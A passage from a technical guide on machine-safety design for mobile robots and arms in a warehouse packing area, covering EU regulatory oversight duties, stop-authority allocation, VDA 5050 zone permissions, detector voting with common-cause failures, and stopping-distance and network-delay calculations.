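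Muting, the temporary, automatic suspension of a safety function, is a more serious exception. ISO 10218-2 has a clause on it. For example, a mobile robot has to be able to enter the cell and dock without the scanners on the open side triggering a stop. If muting switches off too much of the scanners' field, a person who follows the robot in will not trigger a stop either. Muting should cover only the space the robot needs, and only while it is passing. It must never apply to an emergency-stop button, which has to work at all times.

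### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027, so it does not automatically apply to mobile robots that the warehouse already owns. Cristal Standards (2025) reports that ISO and its European counterpart are revising ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, to match the regulation.

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from it and give it a few orders: stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the system must alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The machine must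 not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The supervisor may give these orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule also covers orders to stop, so a broken camera could take away the supervisor's power to stop a robot when it is most needed. The designer can avoid this by making the robot stop automatically when the camera fails. A camera view is enough for supervision but not for what the 2024 draft of ISO 11161 calls "local control", which requires a direct line of sight without mirrors or cameras.

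The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. In the packing area, this could include a learned person detector used to stop an arm. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

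Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the system's output. If the output is a stop, the overseer can decide that the alarm was mistaken and lift that stop through the normal reset, without forcing the robot to move. Any other stops stay in force.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 August 2028. Designers should check the current consolidated text for the date and any changes to how the Act applies to machinery.

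### The authority matrix

The matrix below applies these rules to the packing area. It adds a remote operator who supervises the robots through cameras, and an AI monitor that looks for danger in the camera images. Bystanders include visitors and delivery drivers. "Everything" means all six robots in the area, and stopping one robot also stops any machine that would become dangerous as a result. The entries are a starting point for the risk assessment, not requirements from a standard.

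| Who or what | Stop one robot | Stop a zone | Stop everything | Refuse entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor worker | Yes, with the button on the robot | Yes, with the zone's button | Yes, with a wall button | Yes, with a key switch at the zone |
| Remote operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an alarm on the floor | Yes |
| Fleet control | Mobile robots only | Mobile robots in the zone only | No | Yes, for mobile robots and the humanoid |
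| Each robot | Itself, and a partner while docked or sharing a load | No, but it can request a stop | No | Yes, for space it is using |
| Fixed sensors | Yes, within their span | Yes, if they guard the whole zone | No | Yes, while someone is in the zone |
| AI monitor | Yes | No, but it can alert the remote operator | No | Yes, for a limited time |
| Bystander | Yes, with the button on the robot | Yes, with the zone's button | Yes, with a wall button | No |

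Bystanders have almost the same power to stop robots as floor workers, because they can be in just as much danger. They cannot close a zone in advance, since that requires knowing what work is planned there. The packer and technician can close one in advance, but neither should be able to reopen a zone that the other has closed.

A remote operator can see several zones at once and may notice a danger that nobody on the floor has seen. But the camera image may be delayed or leave out part of the scene, and the network may fail, so remote stops can supplement the buttons and sensors on the floor but not replace them. An alarm lets people know why every robot has suddenly stopped, so they don't assume the robots have broken down and go in to fix them.

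Fleet control has no authority over the arms because it doesn't command them and has no data on where their grippers are. It can hold all the mobile robots to manage traffic, but only through an ordinary software command. Its most important veto is refusing entry, because a robot waiting in the aisle needs no braking distance and leaves no job half finished.

Robots that share a load have to stop together, so each can stop its partner. A robot doesn't need the same power over robots it isn't working with. If any robot could stop the whole area, one bad sensor could halt all six robots. A later section covers whether a robot may refuse an order to move.

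The AI monitor may recognise dangers that a scanner cannot, such as a carton about to slide off the pallet. It may also raise many false alarms, so it should start with the power to stop only one robot at a time. If it refuses a robot entry to a zone, the refusal should lapse unless the monitor renews it or a person confirms it, so that a false alarm doesn't close the zone indefinitely. If tests show that the monitor rarely stops robots needlessly, the designer can let it stop more of them at once. The matrix assigns only the power to object. How the veto reaches the motors determines whether an objection must stop the robot or the robot may take it into account and continue.

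## Blocking vetoes, permissions and advice

Suppose a mobile robot is heading for the docking zone and receives three objections. The packer presses the button on the robot's side, and its safety controller stops the drives. Fleet control withholds permission to enter the zone, so the robot's navigation program keeps it in the aisle. A camera system marks the floor beside the bench as a poor route, and the navigation program looks for another way but may still drive there.

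The packer's button is a blocking veto if no movement command can bypass it. The entry rule is a permission because the robot may not enter without a grant, so withholding the grant works as a veto. The camera system has only an advisory veto, which the navigation program must consider but may overrule.

### Late, lost and wrong messages

| Form | Message late | Message lost | Message wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
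| Blocking stop, triggered by loss of a signal | The robot travels further | The robot stops | A false stop or a missed stop |
| Blocking stop, triggered by a command | The robot travels further | The robot keeps moving | A false stop or a missed stop |
| Permission to enter | The robot waits | The robot waits | The robot enters an occupied zone, or waits for no reason |
| Withdrawal of a permission | The robot may already be inside | The robot carries on until its lease ends | The robot gives up a zone it could have used |
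| Advice | The robot may already have acted | The robot acts without it | The receiver may follow bad advice or overrule good advice |

A robot without permission to enter a zone stays out if it receives no message. Once it has permission, it can continue until a message to stop reaches it. A lease limits how long it can continue without further messages because the permission expires automatically.

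The weakness of advice is that a robot that receives none acts as if there were no objection, so a dead camera system can go unnoticed for weeks. A regular heartbeat signal would reveal the failure, but the designer still has to decide what the robot should do when the heartbeat stops.

The PENALTY zone in VDA 5050, the interface between fleet control and mobile robots, is a good example of advice. It has a factor between 0 and 1 that makes routes through the zone less attractive. Even when the factor is 1, a robot may drive through if it finds no other feasible route. A PENALTY zone around the packer's bench would reduce traffic there, but it would not keep robots away when a pallet blocks the aisle.

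A single setting can also determine how binding a rule is. In a DIRECTED zone, which works like a one-way street, the SOFT setting means robots may deviate from the set direction but should avoid doing so. Under RESTRICTED, they may swerve around an obstacle but must never drive the opposite way. Under STRICT, they must follow the set direction as precisely as their hardware allows.

Some objections have no force. VDA lets robots send free-form information to fleet control but forbids fleet control to use it for decisions. If a robot reported a spill only in that field, the report would appear on a screen, but fleet control could not act on it. An advisory veto needs a receiver that must respond to it, for example by choosing another route or recording why it went ahead.

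### Routes around a veto

A stop button or a refused permission blocks an action only along the routes it covers. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a method for finding the routes it misses. All three work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which funded the research and makes the signing device in their longest case study. Their other cases are constructed examples, which illustrate the method but do not measure how well it works in practice.

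The analyst picks a specific event and lists every way to bring it about, including software updates, maintenance functions, overrides and recovery procedures. The analyst notes whose cooperation each way needs. Machines and people under the same control count as one party, which Wu and colleagues call a trust domain.

A coalition X is a set of parties. It is sufficient if it includes every party needed for at least one feasible route w, or Req(w) ⊆ X, where Req(w) is the set of parties that w needs. A sufficient coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it insufficient.

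For the event "a mobile robot drives into the docking zone", the robot's program normally needs a grant from fleet control (F) and a signal from the arm cell (C) that the arms are out of the way. This route needs {F, C}. But a service engineer (S) can also plug a laptop into the robot's maintenance port, behind a cover, and drive the robot directly without the grant or the signal. That route needs only {S}.

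The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore {F, C} and {S}. The coalition {F, S} is sufficient but not minimal, because the engineer doesn't need fleet control's help. Fleet control can veto entry by the normal route but not through the maintenance port, so it has no veto over whether the robot enters the zone.

The system is weaker than it looks if one administrator has the passwords for both fleet control and the cell's controller. F and C are then a single party, and that administrator alone can send the robot in. Adding a third approval under the same administrator would not help.

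VDA's own operating modes create a similar bypass. In the MANUAL, SERVICE and INTERVENED modes, fleet control does not control the robot. When a robot switches to INTERVENED, it deletes all its zone requests, even if it is inside a RELEASE zone. It may not make new ones. A worker can then steer it into the docking zone from the robot's control panel.

This deletion can also make an occupied zone appear empty to fleet control. A robot in automatic mode deletes its request when it has left a RELEASE zone. If fleet control took every missing request to mean an empty zone, it could send a second robot in while a worker was still steering the first one inside. It should therefore check the first robot's operating mode and position before granting the zone to another robot.

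Removing the maintenance port is rarely practical because the engineer still needs some way to move a broken-down robot. A better solution is to make every route require the cooperation of the person at risk. Suppose the technician (T) takes a key out of the gate switch before entering the cell. While the key is out of the switch, a separate safety circuit prevents robots from driving into the docking zone automatically, and the port works only with the same key. The minimal coalitions are now {F, C, T} and {S, T}, so no robot can drive in by either route as long as the technician keeps the key.

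More generally, a party has a blocking veto over an event when it belongs to every minimal sufficient coalition. This holds only if nobody else can supply its contribution or make it unnecessary. Wu and colleagues propose four tests for this, which can be applied to the technician's key:

- **Altering the rule:** Can someone reprogram the gate circuit so that it ignores the key?
- **Satisfying the rule:** Does anyone else have a duplicate key?
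- **Disabling the rule:** Can someone bridge the switch with a piece of wire?
- **Going round the rule:** Is there another port, or a remote-driving function, that works without the key?

A device can fail one test and pass another. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, diagnostic software opens a route around an interlock that otherwise works properly. In a variant, every command passes through the interlock, but somebody has overridden it so that it never blocks one. A wiring diagram would look the same in both cases.

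In a case study of Havenlon's signing device, signing normally needs five parties under the study's assumptions. But one of them can use a maintenance function to replace the certificates that identify two of the others, which reduces the number needed to three.

The method cannot find unlisted ports, so an installer should ask each manufacturer for every interface that can move the robot and treat an unanswered question as a possible bypass. The method also does not account for the chance that separate parties fail together.

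### Entering a RELEASE zone

Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 adds zones. Highly autonomous robots can now plan their own routes between waypoints, while fleet control uses zones to influence where they go (VDA, 2026). The docking zone would be a RELEASE zone.

A mobile robot with an order to collect a tote from under arm A must ask before it enters the docking zone, even if the order already includes a released waypoint there. It asks by adding a request to its state message, with an identification number, the name of the zone and the status REQUESTED. Entry begins as soon as any part of the robot or its load crosses the boundary. If two RELEASE zones overlap, the robot needs a grant for both.

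These messages are best-effort, so the sender does not check that they arrive. Losing a request is usually harmless because the robot keeps it in its state message, which it sends again whenever something important changes and at least every 30 seconds. The robot waits outside in the meantime.

Fleet control can answer QUEUED, which confirms that it has received the request but does not let the robot in. The VDA specification does not prescribe which robot goes first, because it excludes the traffic-management logic that decides this.

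The answer GRANTED lets the robot enter the zone. The robot acknowledges it by changing the status of its request to GRANTED, and keeps reporting that status while it is in the zone. If the grant gets lost, the robot waits outside an empty zone that fleet control has reserved for it. Fleet control can detect that the status has not changed and resend the grant, but the installer has to define when to resend it.

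A robot that receives the answer REJECTED must stay out. Losing this message does no harm, because a robot that receives no answer in time must also stay out, though it may keep asking.

**Revocation.** Fleet control can withdraw a grant by sending REVOKED. Until the robot acknowledges the message, fleet control must assume the grant is still valid and should not give the same space to another robot. This rule protects other robots but not people. If a technician sees "zone closed" on a screen and walks in before the robot acknowledges the message, the robot may still drive in.

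The text is inconsistent about this acknowledgement. In one sentence, fleet control waits for the status REVOKED, but in another, the robot deletes its request when it receives the revocation. In a separate passage, the robot deletes the request if it has not yet entered the zone and otherwise keeps it with the new status. Installers should check how each make of robot behaves, because a fleet control system that waits for REVOKED might otherwise keep an empty zone reserved forever.

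**Lease.** A grant can include an expiry time, and fleet control can extend the grant by sending a new expiry time. If the lease runs out, the robot changes its status to EXPIRED and responds as it would to a revocation.

Suppose fleet control grants leases of 10 seconds and renews them every 3 seconds. A robot loses its permission only if three renewals in a row go missing. If each message had an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million, but a dead spot in the wireless network can block them all. Shorter leases end an outdated permission sooner but cause more needless stops.

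If a revocation gets lost, fleet control can stop renewing the lease, and the permission then lasts at most another 10 seconds. This assumes the clocks agree, because the expiry is a time of day rather than a countdown. A robot whose clock is 2 seconds slow will keep its permission for 2 seconds too long. The robot may also have stopped inside the zone, so an expired lease doesn't mean the zone is empty.

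### A refused entry is not a safety stop

VDA 5050 is not a safety standard, and VDA excludes cybersecurity from its scope. *What is the VDA 5050?*, a guide from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical development, notes that robots must still comply with local safety standards.

A refusal depends on fleet control's software, a message server, a wireless network and the robot's navigation program. VDA 5050 does not assign a performance level to any of them. The robot could also misjudge its position by half a metre and cross the boundary without detecting it. If the technician is kneeling in the docking zone, the robot's scanners and safety controller must be able to stop it, even if it has a valid grant.

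Some robots cannot process zones, and others support only certain types. Each robot reports which types it supports, so the installer can check whether RELEASE is among them. For a robot that doesn't support it, fleet control can withhold the waypoints beyond the edge of the docking zone. This is less flexible, because fleet control cannot take back a waypoint it has already released by updating the order. It would have to cancel the whole order.

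### Voting among detectors

Several detectors often watch for the same hazard, and the designer has to decide how many of them must agree before the robot stops. Suppose that each scanner on the open side of the arm cell has a probability p = 0.01 of missing a person who steps in, and a probability q = 0.001 of causing a false stop in a given period when nobody is there. If the scanners fail independently, the voting rules give the following results:

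| Rule for stopping | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | p = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
| Any of two | p² = 0.0001 | 2q − q² ≈ 0.002 |
| Both of two | 2p − p² = 0.0199 | q² = 0.000001 |
| Two of three | 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.0003 | 3q² − 2q³ ≈ 0.000003 |

With any-of-two, the system misses a person only if both scanners do, but either scanner can cause a false stop. A false stop under both-of-two requires two simultaneous errors, but a single miss leaves the person unprotected. Two-of-three fails to stop if at least two scanners miss the person. If each scanner misses independently with probability p, exactly two miss with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three miss with probability p³, which gives a total of 3p² − 2p³.

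If M of N detectors must agree to trigger a stop, a false stop requires M false signals, while a missed stop requires N − M + 1 misses. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, therefore recommends drawing two reliability diagrams, one for stopping when necessary and one for avoiding false stops. If either of two scanners can trigger a stop, they back each other up in the first diagram but are separate sources of failure in the second.

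Any-of-two is also simple to build. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook, describes two controllers with their output circuits connected in series, so that either one can break the circuit. Two-of-three needs a third detector and logic to count the votes, and that logic can fail.

Voting makes sense only if the detectors detect the same thing. The light curtain and the gate switch both protect people from arm B, but the gate switch cannot detect a hand reaching through the curtain. If the arm stopped only when both were triggered, it would not stop for the packer's hand. Detectors for different hazards must each be able to stop the robot alone.

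### Failures with a shared cause

The figures in the table assume that the scanners fail independently. But cardboard dust may settle on all of them, or the technician may use the wrong setting on every scanner during the same service. Engineers often describe such failures with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and also affect the other components.

With any-of-two, the probability of a missed stop is then approximately

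βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both scanners, and the second is the chance that both fail separately. With β = 0.15, the result is 0.0015 + 0.00007, or about 0.0016, which is 16 times the figure for independent scanners.

The next table applies the same β to all the rules. In practice, missed stops and false stops may have different beta factors.

| Rule for stopping | Missed stop, independent | Missed stop, β = 0.15 | False stop, independent | False stop, β = 0.15 |
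|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of two | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0184 | 0.000001 | 0.00015 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.000003 | 0.00015 |

Shared causes of failure mainly weaken the protection that the voting rule was meant to improve. Any-of-two loses most of its protection against missed stops, and both-of-two loses most of its protection against false stops. Both-of-two also misses slightly fewer people than it would if failures were independent, because some of the failures coincide. The safety consultancy exida describes this counterintuitive effect in an answer to a customer question.

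Adding scanners of the same kind cannot bring the probability of a missed stop below βp, which is 0.0015 here. Ye finds a similar limit for false stops. When at least two detectors must agree, the false-stop rate is usually close to β times that of a single detector. With β = 0.1, voting reduces false stops about tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

The nuclear industry began collecting field data on shared failures before the oil and gas industry did. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). Among the gas detectors, they found 74 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, 20 of which involved a shared cause. They suggest a beta factor of 15% for gas detectors, compared with 7% in an earlier handbook, and 20% for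 fire dampers instead of 5%.

These numbers may not fit a warehouse, where scanners face dust and passing pallets rather than the salt and corrosion that gas detectors face on an oil platform. The number of shared failures also varied widely between installations, with some having none in certain equipment groups and others having a great many. The *PDS Data Handbook 2021* has updated factors for designers who want generic values. Still, the review found that shared failures were more common than reliability calculations usually assume, which is a good reason not to assume that failures are independent.

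Hauge and colleagues group the causes into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Each suggests a precaution for the packing area. A scanner and a pressure-sensitive mat are less likely to share a design fault than two identical scanners. Mounting the scanners at different heights can keep one pile of cartons from blocking both. If the technician services them on different days, someone may notice a wrong setting before it affects them all.

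### Twenty vetoers

In the packing area, scanners, gate switches, buttons, software monitors and the robots themselves can all object to a movement. If each has a blocking veto, they combine like any-of-two, only with many more members. Suppose there are twenty, and each causes a false stop with a probability of 0.01 per hour. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given hour is

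1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Over an eight-hour shift, the chance of at least one false stop is about 80%. Reducing the hourly chance to 1% would require each vetoer to have a false-stop probability of about 0.0005 per hour, or one false stop in roughly 2,000 hours. If the false stops had a shared cause, they would coincide, so fewer hours would have one, but several alarms would go off together in those hours.

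Permissions add up in the same way. If a robot needs grants from twenty independent systems, and each can respond 99% of the time, all twenty are available only 82% of the time. The robot would then wait almost a fifth of the time, even if no system ever refused.

False stops tempt operators to bypass a safety function. They also lead to extra restarts, and Ye warns that each restart is another chance for human error. Small spans of control limit the effect, but designers should also ask whether every objection needs to be blocking.

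### Choosing a form

A veto should be blocking if a movement could seriously injure someone and there is no time to review the veto first. When arm B swings towards the packer's hand, for example, neither the task program nor a remote operator has time to assess the light curtain's signal. The veto should run through the safety controller and cover every route to movement, including manual modes. If the detectors rarely cause false stops, the natural rule is any-of-two, where either detector can stop the movement. Otherwise, a two-of-three rule, which requires two detectors to agree, reduces false stops with little loss of protection, as long as the detectors do not share too many causes of failure.

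A permission is suitable when the robot can safely wait before it acts. A mobile robot at the edge of the docking zone can wait a minute without endangering anyone, but a humanoid in mid-stride cannot wait for permission to put its foot down. The designer should therefore have the robot ask before it starts moving, and allow enough time for the answer to arrive. If a permission granted by mistake could injure someone, the system also needs a blocking stop.

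Advice is enough when a mistake would do little harm or when the detector is often wrong. Suppose a carton starts to slide off a pallet once in 1,000 hours. A camera system detects 90% of these cases but also has a 1% chance of a false alarm every hour. In 1,000 hours, it gives on average 0.9 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, so only about one warning in twelve is correct.

A blocking veto for this system is worthwhile only if preventing one fall matters more than avoiding about eleven false stops. If the carton contains towels and would land on an empty floor, advice is the better choice, and arm B can place the next carton more carefully. If the carton could fall on the packer, eleven false stops are acceptable, although the designer should look for a better detector. Until there is one, the warning could trigger a brief slowdown instead of a full stop, if slowing down is enough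 to prevent the injury.

The docking zone can use all three forms. A PENALTY zone in front of it discourages robots from passing through, and a RELEASE zone keeps them out until the arms are clear. If a robot enters anyway while the technician is inside, its scanners must stop it without relying on fleet control.

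## How fast a veto must act

A robot keeps moving for some time after a hazard appears. If it needs more space to stop than is available, the veto fails even if every component works. The designer therefore has to add up the delays before deciding how far a safeguard must be from the robot, or whether a stop signal can travel over a wireless network.

### The delay budget

A stop has five stages. A sensor detects the hazard, software or a person decides to stop the robot, and the signal travels to the safety controller. The controller processes the signal and switches its outputs, and then the robot brakes. The decision takes almost no time with a light curtain, because any broken beam triggers a stop, but it can take longer than all the other stages together when it depends on a person watching a screen.

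Suppose a mobile robot drives at v = 1.5 m/s, the four stages before braking take t = 0.35 s, and the robot then slows at a = 1.5 m/s². It travels

vt + v²/2a = 0.525 + 0.75 = 1.275 m.

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.12 s | 0.180 m |
| Decision | 0.05 s | 0.075 m |
| Transmission | 0.10 s | 0.150 m |
| Safety controller | 0.08 s | 0.120 m |
| Braking | 1.00 s | 0.750 m |
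| Total | 1.35 s | 1.275 m |

The safety controller in this example reads its inputs every 0.04 s. A signal that arrives just after a reading waits almost a full cycle, and processing it takes another, so the response-time budget has to allow for two cycles.

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.275 m before it stops when a scanner triggers the veto, so two such robots approaching head-on need 2.55 m between them. If a person has to press a button and takes one second longer than the scanner, a single robot travels 2.775 m. Driving more slowly greatly shortens the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.75 m/s, the robot stops within 0.45 m, about a third of the distance it needs at 1.5 m/s.

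Ding and colleagues list these delays in stopping the robot in their humanoid cell: 11 ms for the light curtain, up to 10 ms for the input module, up to 40 ms for the controller cycle, 30–39 ms for the wireless link, up to 20 ms for reception on the robot, and 0.3–1.0 s for the robot to reach a balanced stand. They put the worst case at about 1.1 s, assuming the wireless link works. If the link has just failed, the robot can take up to 192 ms to detect this, which raises the total to about 1.27 s. The slowest stop in their tests with a broken link took 1.3 s. A person walks about a quarter of a metre in the time between the 1.1 s and 1.27 s estimates, so the installer should use the longer one.

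### How far the light curtain must be from the arm

ISO 13855 is the standard for positioning safeguards. ISO (2024) published its third edition in November 2024 and withdrew the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

- **S** is the separation distance in millimetres between the safeguard's detection zone and the hazard. It must be at least 100 mm.
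- **K** is the speed at which a person approaches: 2000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm, and 1600 mm/s for walking.
- **T** is the overall response time in seconds. It consists of the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance.
- **D_DS** is the reaching distance in millimetres, which is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it.
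- **Z** is a supplement in millimetres for influences such as measurement errors and brakes that lose torque.

For arm B, suppose the safety devices take 0.06 s, the arm takes 0.30 s to stop, and the tolerance is 0.04 s, so T = 0.40 s. With D_DS = 120 mm and Z = 30 mm, the light curtain must be 2000 × 0.40 + 150 = 950 mm from the arm's reach. Because this is more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with K = 1600 mm/s, subject to a minimum distance of 500 mm. This gives 790 mm, and each additional 0.1 s of delay adds 160 mm.

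An installer who measures T must use the highest of ten measurements. Ten stops may not include a rare slow one, such as a stop with a heavy carton and warm brakes, so the installer should measure under the worst conditions the arm will meet.

Older documents use the symbol C instead of D_DS. Ding and colleagues use C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. Pilz warns that the new edition has different and more complex supplements, so copying the old term may give the wrong distance. The standard also does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. If the packer regularly hurries across the aisle, 1600 mm/s is too low.

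### When the robot moves too

If the hazard itself can move towards the person, ISO 13855 adds a further term, S_M, for the distance it covers:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z, where S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_s².

Here v₀ is the robot's speed when the safeguard detects the person, t_s is the response time of the safety controls, a is the robot's possible acceleration before braking, d is its deceleration and t_m is its braking time. For the mobile robot at a constant 1.5 m/s, S_M = 1.5 × 1.35 − 0.75 × 1² = 1.275 m, the same distance as before. Someone walking towards it covers another 1.6 × 1.35 = 2.16 m. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 3.44 m away, plus the supplements.

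Pilz's version of the formula seems to underestimate the distance for a robot that is still speeding up, because it ignores the extra speed the robot then has to brake from. With an acceleration of 1 m/s², it gives 1.30 m, but the robot travels 1.73 m. A designer can avoid the problem by entering the robot's top speed as v₀ and setting a to zero.

Robot arms that share a space with people often use speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm slows or stops as a person comes closer. The formulas come from the specification ISO/TS 15066, and Hartmann and colleagues note that they are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which is normative. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes the required distance as

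S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- **S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s)** is the distance a person covers at speed v_h while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s).
- **S_r = v_rT_r** is the distance the robot covers at speed v_r before it starts braking.
- **S_s** is the robot's braking distance.
- **C** is the distance a part of the body can intrude before the sensor detects it.
- **Z_d** and **Z_r** are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

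The paper works this out for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s, with T_r = 0.08 s, T_s = 0.15 s, C = 0.08 m and 0.02 m for each uncertainty. It gets 0.35 m by assuming that people approach at only 0.8 m/s. At the usual 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 m.

These inputs change as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors as causes. In its example, a robot moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s² needs 1.90 m. If worn brakes reduced the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², it would need 2.25 m, and a scanner field set at installation would be too small.

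Comparing S_p with the current distance also requires care, because the gap can keep shrinking while the robot brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore predicts the smallest distance during the stop.

A simpler method uses two scanner fields around the arm. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the arm runs at full speed while the outer warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the inner protective field. When someone is in the warning field but outside the protective field, the arm's speed is proportional to their distance from the protective field. If the fields end 2 m and 1 m from the arm, it runs at half speed when the packer is 1.5 m away. The designer still has to check that the distance is sufficient at each speed.

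### Heartbeats and watchdogs

On a link with heartbeat signals, a watchdog timer in the receiver restarts with every valid heartbeat. If the timer reaches its limit before the next one arrives, the robot stops. The delay budget must include this limit, because the link may fail just before somebody needs the stop.

The manual page *PROFIsafe*, on a common protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary networks, calculates the response time as

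SFRT = TWCDT + longest ΔT_WD.

SFRT is the safety function response time, and TWCDT is the total delay when every component takes as long as it can. ΔT_WD is the margin between a component's watchdog limit and its worst-case delay. For example, a chain might take at most 200 ms, including up to 100 ms for a wireless link with a watchdog limit of 130 ms. The link's margin is then 30 ms, and if no other component has a larger margin, the response time is 200 + 30 = 230 ms.

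Manufacturers recommend fairly small margins. Lenze's *Setting the FSoE watchdog time and calculation of the reaction time* adds a reserve of 20% to the summed delays of a wired safety network. For PROFIsafe, the recommended maximum is 30%, and *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (PS-cE, 2024) explains that the response-time formula no longer holds above it. To avoid unintended stops, ABB's *AC500-S* (2017), a safety controller manual, also requires the watchdog time to be at least twice the controller's own watchdog setting.

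A shorter timeout causes more false stops, but a longer one lets the robot travel further before it stops. The table is for ten heartbeats a second, assuming each has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Missed heartbeats before a stop | Timeout | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 17 minutes |
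| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 28 hours |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.60 m | 4 months |

On these numbers, waiting for a third or fourth missed heartbeat is well worth the extra 15 cm that each one adds. But real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot drives behind a concrete wall, and a slightly longer timeout then helps much less.

In *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models*, Cañete-Martín, Gómez-Jerez and colleagues (2024) simulated a pressing plant in which two vehicles sent each other their positions once a second. A vehicle stopped after three missed messages and restarted after receiving five in a row. In the worst configuration, 20.6% of the messages were lost, and the vehicle stood still 12.2% of the time, with 5.45 minutes between stops. Each stop therefore lasted roughly 40 seconds, whereas independent losses at the same rate would give stops of about 10 seconds. The plant's production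 fell by 5.9%.

A more robust way of encoding the radio signal reduced the standstill from 12.2% to 1.2% of the time, and moving the base station also helped. Improving the radio link is a better remedy than extending the timeout. The timeout was already 3 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 4.5 m before it begins to brake.

### Measured network delays

A single late message can stop the robot, so the average delay is of little use for setting a watchdog. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent safety messages over three kinds of network in an ordinary office with other Wi-Fi traffic. They recorded 10,000 cycles for each configuration.

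| Network | Safety protocol: mean | Safety protocol: maximum | With encryption: mean | With encryption: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4.3 ms | 8.3 ms | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 85.9 ms | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 27.0 ms | 52.4 ms | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

Wi-Fi was about five times as fast as 5G on average but had the longest delays. The researchers conclude that 5G allows a shorter watchdog timeout because its worst-case delay is bounded. The measurements only partly support this. At ten heartbeats a second, a robot receives 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so a test of 10,000 cycles can easily miss a delay that would stop the robot every day. Deutsche Telekom and Ericsson, which both sell 5G networks, also supported the work.

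The network accounts for only part of a veto's delay. Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, timed an emergency-stop signal from the button over private 5G to the controller and back. The round trip took 66.8 ms on average and 113.5 ms at most. Adding up the longest delay in each part gave 149.6 ms, from which they derive a safety distance of 0.3 m for a hand moving at 2 m/s. This distance covers only the signal delay, so an installer has to add the distance the hand travels while the machine stops.

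The equipment stayed in one place in both experiments, but mobile robots move between radio cells, and this handover can interrupt the connection. *TARMM* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured round trips between smartphones and a server in a university building. On 5G, 99% took less than 40 ms when the phones stayed still and less than 124 ms when a phone moved around the floor. During one handover, the delay exceeded 1.5 s. A large share of round trips over the building's Wi-Fi 6 took more than 200 ms, far worse than in the office test, even though traffic was light. Wi-Fi results depend on the building, so the installer has to measure on site.

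Much lower delays are possible. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) reports a factory trial with a median delay of 0.8 ms and 99.9% of delays below 1.3 ms. That network was configured for fast, very reliable messages, whereas the one in the 2026 office test was configured for general broadband.

A dedicated safety radio doesn't remove the handover problem either. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) tested a portable stop button that switches between cells. The handover took about half a second or more. When the signal was weak, 99% of handovers were complete within 0.95 s, though a few took up to about 2.6 s. A watchdog limit of 0.2 s would stop a robot at every such handover, while a limit of 1 s would let it travel another 1.5 m. The researchers suggest fitting two radios, or switching cells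 only where it is safe. The packing area is small enough for one access point to cover it all, which avoids handovers. Ding and colleagues used this arrangement for their humanoid.

### Why a VDA 5050 message cannot carry a safety stop

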